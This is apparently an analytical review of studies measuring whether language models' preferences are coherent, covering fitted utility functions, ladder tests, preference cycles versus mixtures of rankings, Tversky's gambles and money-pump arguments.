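where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Another number, the scale κ, converts utility into logits. This simple function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven open models. All twelve were averse to risk, but by different amounts. Take a safe portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 40%. With β = 0.0031, the estimate for Qwen 3 8B, the risky portfolio is worth 6.6 and the safe one 5.6. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the safe one is worth 5.0 and the risky one −0.2. Both models have orderly preferences, but they would invest a client's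 money differently.

Training can also replace one such function with another, so a utility function that fits a model's choices need not be a lasting feature of the model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0045 and recovered 0.00456 on new portfolios; they trained another copy toward 0.0001 and recovered 0.000087. Both estimates are close to their targets, but the targets fall just outside the 95% intervals implied by the standard errors, contrary to the paper's claim. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

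### Improving an option in seven steps

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They wanted to know whether a model would still prefer an option that got better in the respect that made it attractive.

Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a working one, and a working one to a free dental check-up. If it also prefers the check-up to the excellent generator, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can fit them.

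Ajayi and colleagues took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each original and its six variants formed a seven-step "ladder", with the original in the middle. They then gave GPT-5.5 the steps of each ladder in shuffled order and dropped the ladder if the model couldn't restore the intended order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed this and two other checks.

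The model then compared each step of each ladder with the same 30 statements, in 20 trials per pair, half in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, a seven-point curve shows how often the model chose the ladder statement at each step, from worst to best. The main score is the share of these 3,000 curves that never fall.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
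| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 without it, but GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. Size didn't predict the score. Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones might make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

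The models nearly always chose the better step when they saw two steps of a ladder side by side. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves never fell. This resembles Hsee's dinnerware experiment, in which people ranked the two sets correctly only when they saw both. Ambiguity in the ladder can't easily explain the models' results, because they agreed with its order in direct comparisons.

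### How often a consistent chooser would fail

A curve can fall without the model's preferences forming a cycle. For example, a model might choose A over B 90% of the time and A-plus over B 85% of the time. Because models nearly always choose A-plus over A, this dip violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the ranking is still A-plus, then A, then B. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it, and Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many of the dips fall that far.

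A curve with seven points also has six steps, any of which can go down. If every step were equally and independently likely to go down, GPT-5.4's 41.3% would correspond to about 14% of its steps going down, and Opus 4.6's 80.1% to fewer than 4%.

Noise alone can cause many failures. Ajayi and colleagues give 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a coherent curve. If those were a model's true chances of choosing the ladder statement, and the experimenter drew 20 independent answers at each step, the observed curve would have no dips only about 40% of the time. A perfectly consistent but noisy chooser would therefore score about the same as GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

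The experiment was probably less noisy than that. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero, so repeated answers to one prompt should mostly agree. If they agreed completely, a chooser with fixed values and a fixed position bias would score 100%. Its share would be 0%, 50% or 100% at each step, and would rise as the statement improved. The models' shares were mostly close to 0% or 100%, as this would predict, but they still fell. Sampling noise therefore probably doesn't explain all the dips. Small changes in wording between steps could shift a model's answer in the same direction in all 20 trials, which would look like a firm preference.

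The paper's other measures don't settle how much of the failure is noise:

- The closest curve that never changes direction explained 93% of the variation on average, as it would if a consistent chooser were slightly noisy.
- A statistical test found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues infer that a low main score alongside such a trend means real incoherence, but a noisy, consistent chooser would produce the same combination.
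- Knowing a statement's step helped to predict held-back choices in 95.1% of the cases tested, which again shows that the steps matter and not that the dips are real.

Ajayi and colleagues define two checks that would be more useful, but they report no results for either. One resamples the answers to estimate how often noise would produce a dip, and the other counts only the dips too large to attribute to chance. Both would need care at a temperature of zero, because 20 nearly identical answers provide much less information than 20 independent ones.

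The main score can also make a model look more coherent than it is. A flat curve never falls, so a model that rejected every ladder statement would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rise significantly, so at least 22% pass without a significant rise. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, 86.1% of curves rise significantly, but only 25.3% never fall. Part of the gap between their scores arises because Opus more often gives the same answer at every step, not because it is more coherent.

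Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between subjects. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% for personal freedom. They take this as evidence against simple noise as the explanation, because they expect noise to affect all subjects equally. But noise is most likely to change a choice when the options are close in value, and some subjects may have more close comparisons than others. The samples are also tiny, with four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion, another low-scoring subject.

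### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, which require a reversal of the majority choice. Buchanan and Foster likewise scored only the direction of each preference in their tests of monotonicity and transitivity. Ajayi and colleagues counted any fall in a curve, however small. A model could have cycles in under 1% of triples and still fail most of the ladder test, because a fall from 90% to 85% counts as a failure there but doesn't reverse the majority choice.

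The options also differ in difficulty. A portfolio has two numbers, return and risk. A model can compare digits to see which portfolio has the higher return and lower risk, and can trade return against risk by something close to a formula. Ladder statements are sentences about politics, money or well-being, and a new version changes the wording as well as the amount of the good thing. The portfolio results show that models can make orderly trade-offs when the relevant quantities are explicit, but not that the same models value a philosophical poem and a water filter guide in an equally orderly way.

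The studies also differ in how tightly they constrain the utility function. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own rating and variance, about 1,000 fitted numbers in all. Their held-back comparisons involved outcomes that the fit had already rated from other pairs, so they tested whether it could predict missing comparisons within a fixed set. If a model consistently preferred a broken generator to a working one, the fit would give the broken one a higher rating. Ajayi and colleagues fixed the right order in advance, and a model could fail by ranking new versions of an outcome in a way that didn't follow from its liking for the original. Buchanan and Foster's function was the most restrictive, with one number for risk and one for scale. It still fitted well, but only within a grid of portfolios.

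Ajayi and colleagues already have the data for a fairer comparison. Their models compared the steps of each ladder with one another and with the 30 other statements, so they could count the triples in which A-plus usually beats A, A usually beats B, and B usually beats A-plus. That would give a cycle rate comparable to the one in *Utility Engineering*, for options chosen to be close together. A low rate would mean that most of the dips change how strong a preference is without changing the ranking.

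Either count would be weak evidence about sequences, because Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as amounts of money, and told Opus 4.6 to vary quality, not the number of items. Adding a task that a model likes also turns A into A-plus, and Haiku 4.5 seemed to reject this kind of improvement in Gambee's experiment. A ladder for sequences could start with one such task and add another at each step, and the comparison statements could include the opt-out. If the tasks don't interfere with one another, a model with additive preferences would choose the sequence more often each time it got longer.

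## Whether preference cycles are noise or several rankings

If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it may have one ranking but make random errors. It may instead have several consistent rankings and answer from a different one each time. Or it may compare options in a way that doesn't produce a ranking at all. *Testing Transitivity*, a paper on human choice, likewise separates random error and changing preferences from truly intransitive behavior.

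Cycles caused by random error disappear as the experimenter collects more answers. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and follows that ranking 60% of the time on every pair. With one answer per pair, its choices form a cycle 24% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, its majority choices form a cycle about 2% of the time. Cycles from either of the other two sources remain however many answers the experimenter collects.

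### Condorcet's three rankings

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that voters with consistent rankings can produce a cyclic majority. The same arithmetic applies to a single chooser who draws one of three rankings at random for each answer:

| Ranking, best to worst | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

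Each column has two yeses, so a chooser that uses each ranking a third of the time will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The majority choices form a cycle even though every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with an academic adviser who always picks the closer of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes from day to day, and her choices over a term form this cycle. A language model's ranking of tasks could similarly change with the criterion it uses, with the filter guide first for usefulness, the deep-sea creature first for originality, and the poem first for brevity.

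### The most that a mixture can produce

No ranking can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so every ranking agrees with at most two of those three statements. Let π_k be the share of answers that come from ranking k, and n_k the number of the three statements that ranking k agrees with. Then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = Σ π_k n_k ≤ 2

because n_k is never more than 2 and the shares add up to 1. Condorcet's example reaches the limit exactly. If all three probabilities are above two thirds, their sum is above 2, and no mixture of rankings can produce them, however many rankings it contains. Adding coin flips doesn't help, because they pull each probability toward 50% and the sum toward 1.5.

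A single ranking with errors has to meet a different condition, that each majority choice follows the ranking. The two conditions together sort three options into four cases:

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | One ranking with errors? | Mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 1.8 | possible | possible |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | possible | impossible |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | impossible | possible |
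| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 | impossible | impossible |

The second row shows another adviser from Regenwetter and colleagues' example. He usually picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. His choices look more orderly than the first adviser's, but no set of daily rankings could produce them. Only the last row suggests a chooser with no ranking.

Observed shares are estimates, so a sum slightly above 2 is weak evidence that the true sum exceeds 2. With 100 answers per pair, the excess of 0.1 in the last row is only about 1.3 standard errors. The same excess would be two standard errors with about 250 answers per pair.

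A sum below 2 doesn't prove that the chooser has a mixture of rankings either. A chooser that followed the cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would pick each option in a pair 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent, without ever using a ranking.

### Tversky's gambles

A simple rule can produce cycles without any underlying ranking of the options. For example, an employer might pick the more intelligent of two applicants if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise pick the more experienced. Suppose X, Y and Z score 120, 123 and 126 for intelligence, and X has the most experience and Z the least. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence.

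Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to get people to use this rule. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, the fifth paid $4.00 with probability 11/24, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbors by payoff and between the first and fifth by probability.

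In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students chose roughly in this way. Tversky tested those eight over five weeks, asking about each pair 20 times. One student picked the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles but picked the first gamble over the fifth only 15% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterward. When the interviewer asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

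Tversky reported significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight students. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one violation was significant under the correct distribution. The correction had little influence. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

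They also object that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a person has intransitive preferences, because a mixture of rankings can cause the same violation. The sum limit is the better test. The first student chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60%, and the fifth over the first 85%. These rates sum to 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2, but with 20 answers per pair that excess is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17.

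Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limit to 107 data sets in which many people each answered the questions. Twelve fell outside what mixtures of rankings can produce, but only four did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. These data are weaker evidence about individuals, because pooling people's answers can cancel one person's cycle against another's. But they also looked at studies of people who answered the same questions many times, and concluded that much of the evidence for intransitive preferences is consistent with rankings that vary from moment to moment.

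Tversky predicted where the cycles would occur and in which direction. His case rests partly on that prediction, which the sum limit does not take into account. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his lottery task and found that many people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Without such a prediction, it can be hard to tell a rule like the employer's from a mixture of rankings.

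Regenwetter and colleagues show that the number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a chooser is from having a ranking. If a chooser's choices fit a ranking of 102 options perfectly, reversing one choice creates one three-option cycle when the two options are two places apart, but 100 when they are the first and the last. The share of triples with cycles, which Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used, therefore depends on which choices are reversed as well as on how many.

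### Several rankings in seven models

Chawla and colleagues proposed that language models' preference cycles come from mixtures of rankings. They tested seven models with published weights on four sets of 50 items. With two of the sets, the models made value judgments about which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. With the other two, they made factual judgments about which US city had the larger population or which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

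They first tested whether one score per item could explain the choices. They scored each item by its average share of wins and fitted a curve that converts the difference between two scores into a chance of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the violations of strong stochastic transitivity in the simulated and real answers. The violations were almost always larger in the real answers. Even within a single wording and order, the excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

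This result rules out a single ranking whose noise depends only on the gap between scores, but not one whose noise differs from pair to pair, as in the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five sets of ratings:

P(i over j) = Σ π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(r_ik − r_jk))) ]

For each answer, the model draws rating set k with probability π_k. It then chooses by coin flip with probability α_k, and otherwise by the Bradley–Terry formula with that set's ratings. Suppose the model draws the first set for 70% of answers, a fifth of which are coin flips, and the filter guide's rating in that set is 2 above the poem's. It draws the second set for the other 30%, with no coin flips, and there the filter guide's rating is 1 below the poem's. The model then picks the filter guide 80% of the time with the first set and 27% with the second,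 or 64% overall.

To summarize how many rankings a model seems to use, they calculated an effective number,

exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k)

This number is 1 if one ranking has the whole share and 2 if two rankings have equal shares. Shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. Asterisks in the table mark fits in which the estimation procedure had not settled properly.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
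|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one ranking, which puts saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The human answers come from many people and split into three rankings. The largest (59%) resembles Gemma 4's. Another (26%) is nearly the opposite and puts saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women. The third (15%) has no clear relation to Gemma 4's.

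Gemma 4 also has a single ranking for cities and another for half-lives, but its effective number of rankings for jokes is 3.12, the second highest. The number of rankings therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and subject. For some models, a single ranking of jokes or moral dilemmas would be an average of several that disagree, which is relevant to whether such a model counts as one agent.

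### Are the extra rankings values?

City populations and half-lives have correct answers, yet four of the seven models have an effective number of rankings of about 2 or more on each. The extra rankings can't reflect different values, and Chawla and colleagues attribute them to persistent confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it third in two rankings with a combined share of 41%, and 41st in its main ranking.

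Confusion of this kind could also affect the moral dilemmas. A model might misread one kind of pedestrian or react oddly to one phrase, and the fit would represent this as a second ranking that differs mainly in that item's position. The human split looks more like a difference in values because it reverses the treatment of whole groups, such as children and executives. Gemma 3 12B's two rankings have no such interpretation. One, for instance, protects pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers.

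The highest effective numbers are the least reliable. They are close to 5, the maximum the fit allows, so the true number could be higher, or the fit could be using all five rankings to approximate choices that don't come from a mixture. In tests on simulated choices, Chawla and colleagues recovered a single ranking almost perfectly, but their estimates were worse with five rankings, especially for those with small shares. They say recovery is faithful with up to four rankings, although the simulations they describe had one, two, three or five. Recovery failed when most of the answers were coin flips.

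The simulated choices all came from mixtures of this form, so they show that the method can find several rankings when these exist, but not whether it would report several for a chooser that has only one. Suppose, as an example of how that could happen, that a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 60%. Every majority choice fits the ranking A, B, C. A Bradley–Terry model fits badly, predicting 68%, 68% and 82%. The closest mixture of rankings fits much better, predicting 83%, 83% and 67%. It gives A, B, C a share of two thirds and each of Condorcet's other two rankings a share of one sixth, for an effective number of 2.4. But the mixture is still wrong, because the observed shares for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.2, and no mixture of rankings can exceed 2.

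A further test by Chawla and colleagues gives some evidence that the mixture is not just fitting errors peculiar to single pairs. They left a fifth of the pairs out of each fit and then predicted the choices on those pairs. Fitting such errors would not help to predict other pairs, yet the mixture did as well as or better than a single set of ratings in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They were small or absent on jokes and cities, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to the fits there being close to one ranking. But five of the seven models have an effective number of rankings well above 1 on jokes, and four do on cities, so many of those extra rankings seem to add little predictive power.

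Better prediction on new pairs also doesn't distinguish a mixture from a rule like the employer's, which treats many pairs similarly. Chawla and colleagues name comparison along several dimensions as another possible cause of cycles, but the only alternative models they fitted were versions of the Bradley–Terry model with one set of ratings.

A mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and subject, the effective number of rankings is 1.00, yet all eight have significantly more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than one score per item can explain. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, one of these eight, has an excess of 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study.

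The existing data could settle part of this question. Bradley–Terry noise and coin flips both keep the sum of a triple's shares at or below 2, so the mixture formula never predicts a higher sum. Counting the triples whose sum exceeds 2 by more than sampling error would show how often the formula must fail. The paper does not report this count.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less sign of mixtures of rankings. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence scenes and asked which was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. A model might have to choose between a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a man blocking his wife from leaving home.

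Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of scenes, from most to least severe, and showed each block in two orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. Instead of sampling answers, they read each model's probability of starting its answer with "1" or "2". The shares therefore have no sampling error. They tested each set against three conditions:

| Condition | Sets that met it |
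|---|---|
| Every majority choice follows one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice follows one ranking with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choice among seven options are rankings, so random choice would produce far fewer than 36 rankings in 60 sets. In 15 of the 24 sets without a ranking, only one of the 35 triples formed a cycle. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and half of its sets met the 90% condition. DeepSeek V3.2 had a ranking in 9 sets, but none met the 90% condition. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when the models' choices are transitive, one ranking usually explains them better than a mixture of rankings does, and that most models hold the ranking weakly.

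However, some of those rankings come from the order of the scenes. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one block, Llama 4 had a ranking in both orders, and both rankings are counted among the 36, but they disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs, so the model was choosing almost entirely by position.

The mixture condition can also fail when a single ranking describes a model's choices almost perfectly. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time, the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A are 99.9%, 99.9% and 5%. They sum to 2.048, so no mixture of rankings can produce them exactly. In one set, Llama 4 followed a single ranking at 90% or above on every pair but failed the condition. Wasson and colleagues don't report how far the failing sets were from the nearest mixture, so the 47 failures may include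 many near misses.

### How both results can be right

The two studies would draw different conclusions from the same choices. If a model chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, Wasson and colleagues would find one ranking and rule out a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues would find a shortfall of 30 percentage points and treat it as evidence against a single ranking, and their mixture would fit better than one set of ratings. In effect, Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture is exactly right, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a Bradley–Terry model. A mixture can easily predict better than that model without being exactly right.

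Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" more narrowly than Wasson and colleagues do. Chawla and colleagues mean a model with one fixed score per item plus independent noise of the same kind for every item. Wasson and colleagues let the items' utilities vary together in any way, which amounts to allowing any mixture of rankings. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose as an alternative to random utility models is therefore a random utility model in the wider sense. Rejecting the wider model is evidence against every mixture of rankings, while rejecting the narrower one is evidence only against a single set of scores with simple noise.

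How the answers were combined may matter as much as the tests. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the single-ranking condition and the mixture condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash met the mixture condition on average, even though none of its 12 sets did. Averaging can create such apparent evidence for a mixture because it can bring choices that no mixture fits back within the condition's limits. It cannot have the opposite effect, because an average of mixtures is always another mixture.

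Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. In two of the wordings for jokes, they told the model it was a comedian. If a model ranks jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the pooled answers will look like a mixture even though each prompt produces one ranking. They checked that violations of strong stochastic transitivity remained within each wording and order, but this doesn't show that several rankings remained too. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording would test whether they did.

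The remaining differences could matter too. The studies share no models. One used open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other used mostly larger commercial ones. The items also differ. The people in the path of a car vary in a few repeated features, such as age and profession, while the moral scenes vary in many ways at once.

Wasson and colleagues also switched off reasoning, whereas some of the models in the other study reasoned before they answered. A model that reasons could settle on one standard of judgment in one answer and another in the next, and so really draw from several rankings. Liu and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, when they found that step-by-step reasoning often made older models less transitive. On the summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 94.8% to 74.0% for Gemma-2-9B. But reasoning can't be the only cause of apparent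 mixtures, because Qwen 2.5 14B, a non-reasoning model, has an effective number of 4.48 on half-lives. Testing one model on the same items with and without reasoning would show how much reasoning contributes.

### Several rankings can hide additivity

None of these studies used tasks or sequences, but a mixture of rankings would also affect the test of additivity. Suppose a model has three sets of values for the filter guide and the creature task, uses each set a third of the time, and always adds values correctly, with doing nothing worth zero.

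| Set of values | Filter guide | Creature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Third | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The model picks each task over doing nothing two times in three, but picks the sequence over doing nothing only one time in three. Haiku 4.5's ratings follow the same pattern, with doing nothing below tasks that Haiku liked and above sequences of those tasks. A mixture could therefore produce Haiku's reversal even if every set of values in the mixture were additive.

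The explanation works only if Haiku's answers about single tasks are fairly evenly split. Any additive set of values that ranks both tasks above doing nothing also ranks the sequence above doing nothing. If Haiku picks each task over doing nothing 90% of the time, both tasks must rank above doing nothing in at least 80% of its answers, so it should pick the sequence at least 80% of the time. For the sequence to lose to doing nothing more often than it wins, the rates at which Haiku picks each task over doing nothing must average less than 75%. Checking this requires the raw counts of those choices.

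## What an inconsistent chooser can lose

If Haiku 4.5 likes the filter guide and the creature task individually but would rather do nothing than do both, its preferences are unusual, but it doesn't obviously lose anything. Cyclic preferences are considered worse because they can expose a chooser to a money pump. Non-additive preferences can also cost a chooser money, but only if it makes each decision without considering the others.

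### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Complete and transitive preferences over a finite set have a utility function, but only the order of its numbers means anything. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when the distances between the numbers mean something too. They considered choices among lotteries, such as an even chance of getting the poem or the filter guide. As in Mazeika and colleagues' lottery test, a chooser that maximizes expected utility values each lottery at the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities:

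U(lottery) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms one by one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The first two are completeness and transitivity, which here apply to lotteries as well as to single options. The other two concern chance:

- Independence: if the chooser prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% leads to the same thing. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
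- Continuity: if the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The name "independence" is confusing here because conjoint measurement uses it for a different condition. In a lottery between the poem and the filter guide, the model does only one of the tasks, so they can't affect each other, whereas in a sequence it does both, so one can affect the other.

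None of the axioms requires the value of a sequence to equal the sum of its tasks' values. In this theory, an outcome describes everything the chooser cares about, so the filter guide followed by the creature task is a single outcome with its own utility. Suppose a chooser gives doing nothing a utility of 0, the filter guide 2.0, the creature task 1.5 and the sequence −0.5, and values every lottery at its expected utility. This chooser satisfies all four axioms, even though it has the same reversal as Haiku.

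Additivity would need a further condition. Suppose one coin toss gives both tasks or neither, and another gives either the filter guide or the creature task. Each task has a 50% chance under either toss. A chooser with additive utilities is indifferent between the tosses, because both are worth 1.75. The chooser with Haiku's reversal values the first at −0.25 and the second at 1.75. The axioms allow both sets of preferences but rule out cycles.

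### A money pump over three tasks

Suppose a model prefers the filter guide to the creature task, the creature task to the poem, and the poem to the filter guide. Its assigned task is the filter guide, and it has ten credits that it wants to keep. Each of its preferences is strong enough that a difference of a few credits doesn't change it. A seller then offers three swaps, each for a fee of one credit:

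| Offer | Why the model accepts | Task it now has | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | Filter guide | 10 |
| Swap the filter guide for the poem | Prefers the poem to the filter guide | Poem | 9 |
| Swap the poem for the creature task | Prefers the creature task to the poem | Creature task | 8 |
| Swap the creature task for the filter guide | Prefers the filter guide to the creature task | Filter guide | 7 |

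The model has its original task back and three fewer credits, and the seller can start again. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts to offer a new professor, and the higher a contract's rank, the lower its salary. The professor pays the dean $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

A chooser with cyclic preferences can lose money even if only one swap in the cycle carries a fee. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone with cyclic tastes in pizza who pays a penny to replace mushroom with pineapple, then accepts two free swaps that lead back to mushroom. This is a loss only if what the chooser gives up matters to it. Yudkowsky suggests that the penny can stand for wasted time. Credits that buy nothing may not matter to a language model, so giving them away may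 not be a loss.

A real model's answers are noisy, so one completed circuit is weak evidence of a cyclic preference. If the fee is too small to affect the choices, a model that flips a coin at each offer completes the circuit one time in eight, and a model that follows the cycle 70% of the time on each pair completes it 34% of the time. The seller can distinguish them by also offering the trades in reverse. The cyclic model completes the reverse circuit only 3% of the time, while the coin-flipping model and any model whose choices fit Bradley–Terry ratings complete both circuits equally often. With ratings of 2, 1 and 0, a model completes either circuit about 6% of the time.

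Position bias makes a money pump possible with only two tasks. Suppose a model rates the filter guide 1 above the poem but adds 2.3 to whichever option comes first. If the seller always lists the swap first, the model trades the filter guide for the poem 79% of the time. After that trade, it trades back 96% of the time, so it pays both fees in about three runs out of four. Wang and colleagues argued that position-driven cycles are incoherent whatever their cause, and they are right about a model that has to deal with a seller like this one.

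### Foresight and refusing to trade

One reply is that a sensible chooser would foresee where the swaps lead. Suppose the model knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. If it had the creature task, it would pay to return to the filter guide. Accepting the creature task therefore means ending with the filter guide and three fewer credits, while keeping the poem means ending with the poem and one fewer. The model prefers the poem, so it keeps it, having paid one credit for a swap it wanted.

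Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version, and so he changes the offers. In his "Upfront Money Pump", the model again starts with the filter guide. The seller makes these offers in order and leaves as soon as the model accepts one:

1. Pay one credit and keep the filter guide.
2. Swap the filter guide for the creature task, free of charge.
3. Swap the filter guide for the poem, free of charge.

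A model that declined all three offers would keep the filter guide and all its credits. But it knows that it would accept the poem if it reached the last offer. Declining the creature task would therefore leave it with the poem, and it prefers the creature task, so it would take it. Refusing to pay the seller a credit would then leave it with the creature task, and it would rather have the filter guide and one credit less. Its foresight therefore leads it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

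The order of the offers also avoids a technical objection to another of Gustafsson's designs, in which the seller repeats offers that the chooser has rejected. That design works only if the chooser expects to choose sensibly even after making a mistake, which it might reasonably doubt. In the upfront version, a chooser that looks ahead should accept the first offer, and then it has no more choices to predict. Gustafsson extends this version to cycles of any length, and to a longer series of offers in which the chooser pays over $1,000,000.

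A model could still escape by refusing every offer, but it would have to turn down the poem at the last offer even though it prefers the poem to the filter guide. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan one would not follow if deciding afresh. Gustafsson discusses six versions and rejects them all. If the model acts against its preference, it is irrational, because its preferences already take account of everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the cycle, so this is no defence of cyclic preferences. If the plan makes it unable to accept later offers, it has used an option that wasn't among the offers, and a high enough cost for that option would put it back in the pump.

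The model might also dislike the very fact of being pumped. Gustafsson replies that this amounts to caring about sunk costs. By the time the model considers the last swap in the original circuit, it can no longer keep the filter guide for free, so the lost chance shouldn't affect its decision.

Gustafsson's answers concern what is rational for a chooser with given preferences, and they are less persuasive as predictions of what software will lose. A developer could write an agent that ignores all unsolicited offers. Gustafsson might call some of its refusals irrational, but it would keep its credits. In his view, preferences are irrational if they make a pump possible, because a chooser's rationality can't depend on its luck in avoiding sellers. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Predicting how much a language model will lose through its cycles also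 requires knowing who will make the offers and whether the model has any protection.

### When values that don't add cost something

Suppose a chooser values A at 2 credits, B at 2 and both together at 3. A and B might be two poems on similar subjects, so that the second is less interesting after the first. There is no cycle here, and these values are compatible with all four axioms. Whether the chooser loses money depends on what it compares when it decides:

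| Offer | Judges each deal alone | Judges its total holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A for 1.8 | A is worth 2, so it buys | A adds 2, so it buys |
| Buy B for 1.8 | B is worth 2, so it buys | B adds only 1, so it declines |
| Sell both for 3.1 | The pair is worth 3, so it sells | It has no pair to sell |
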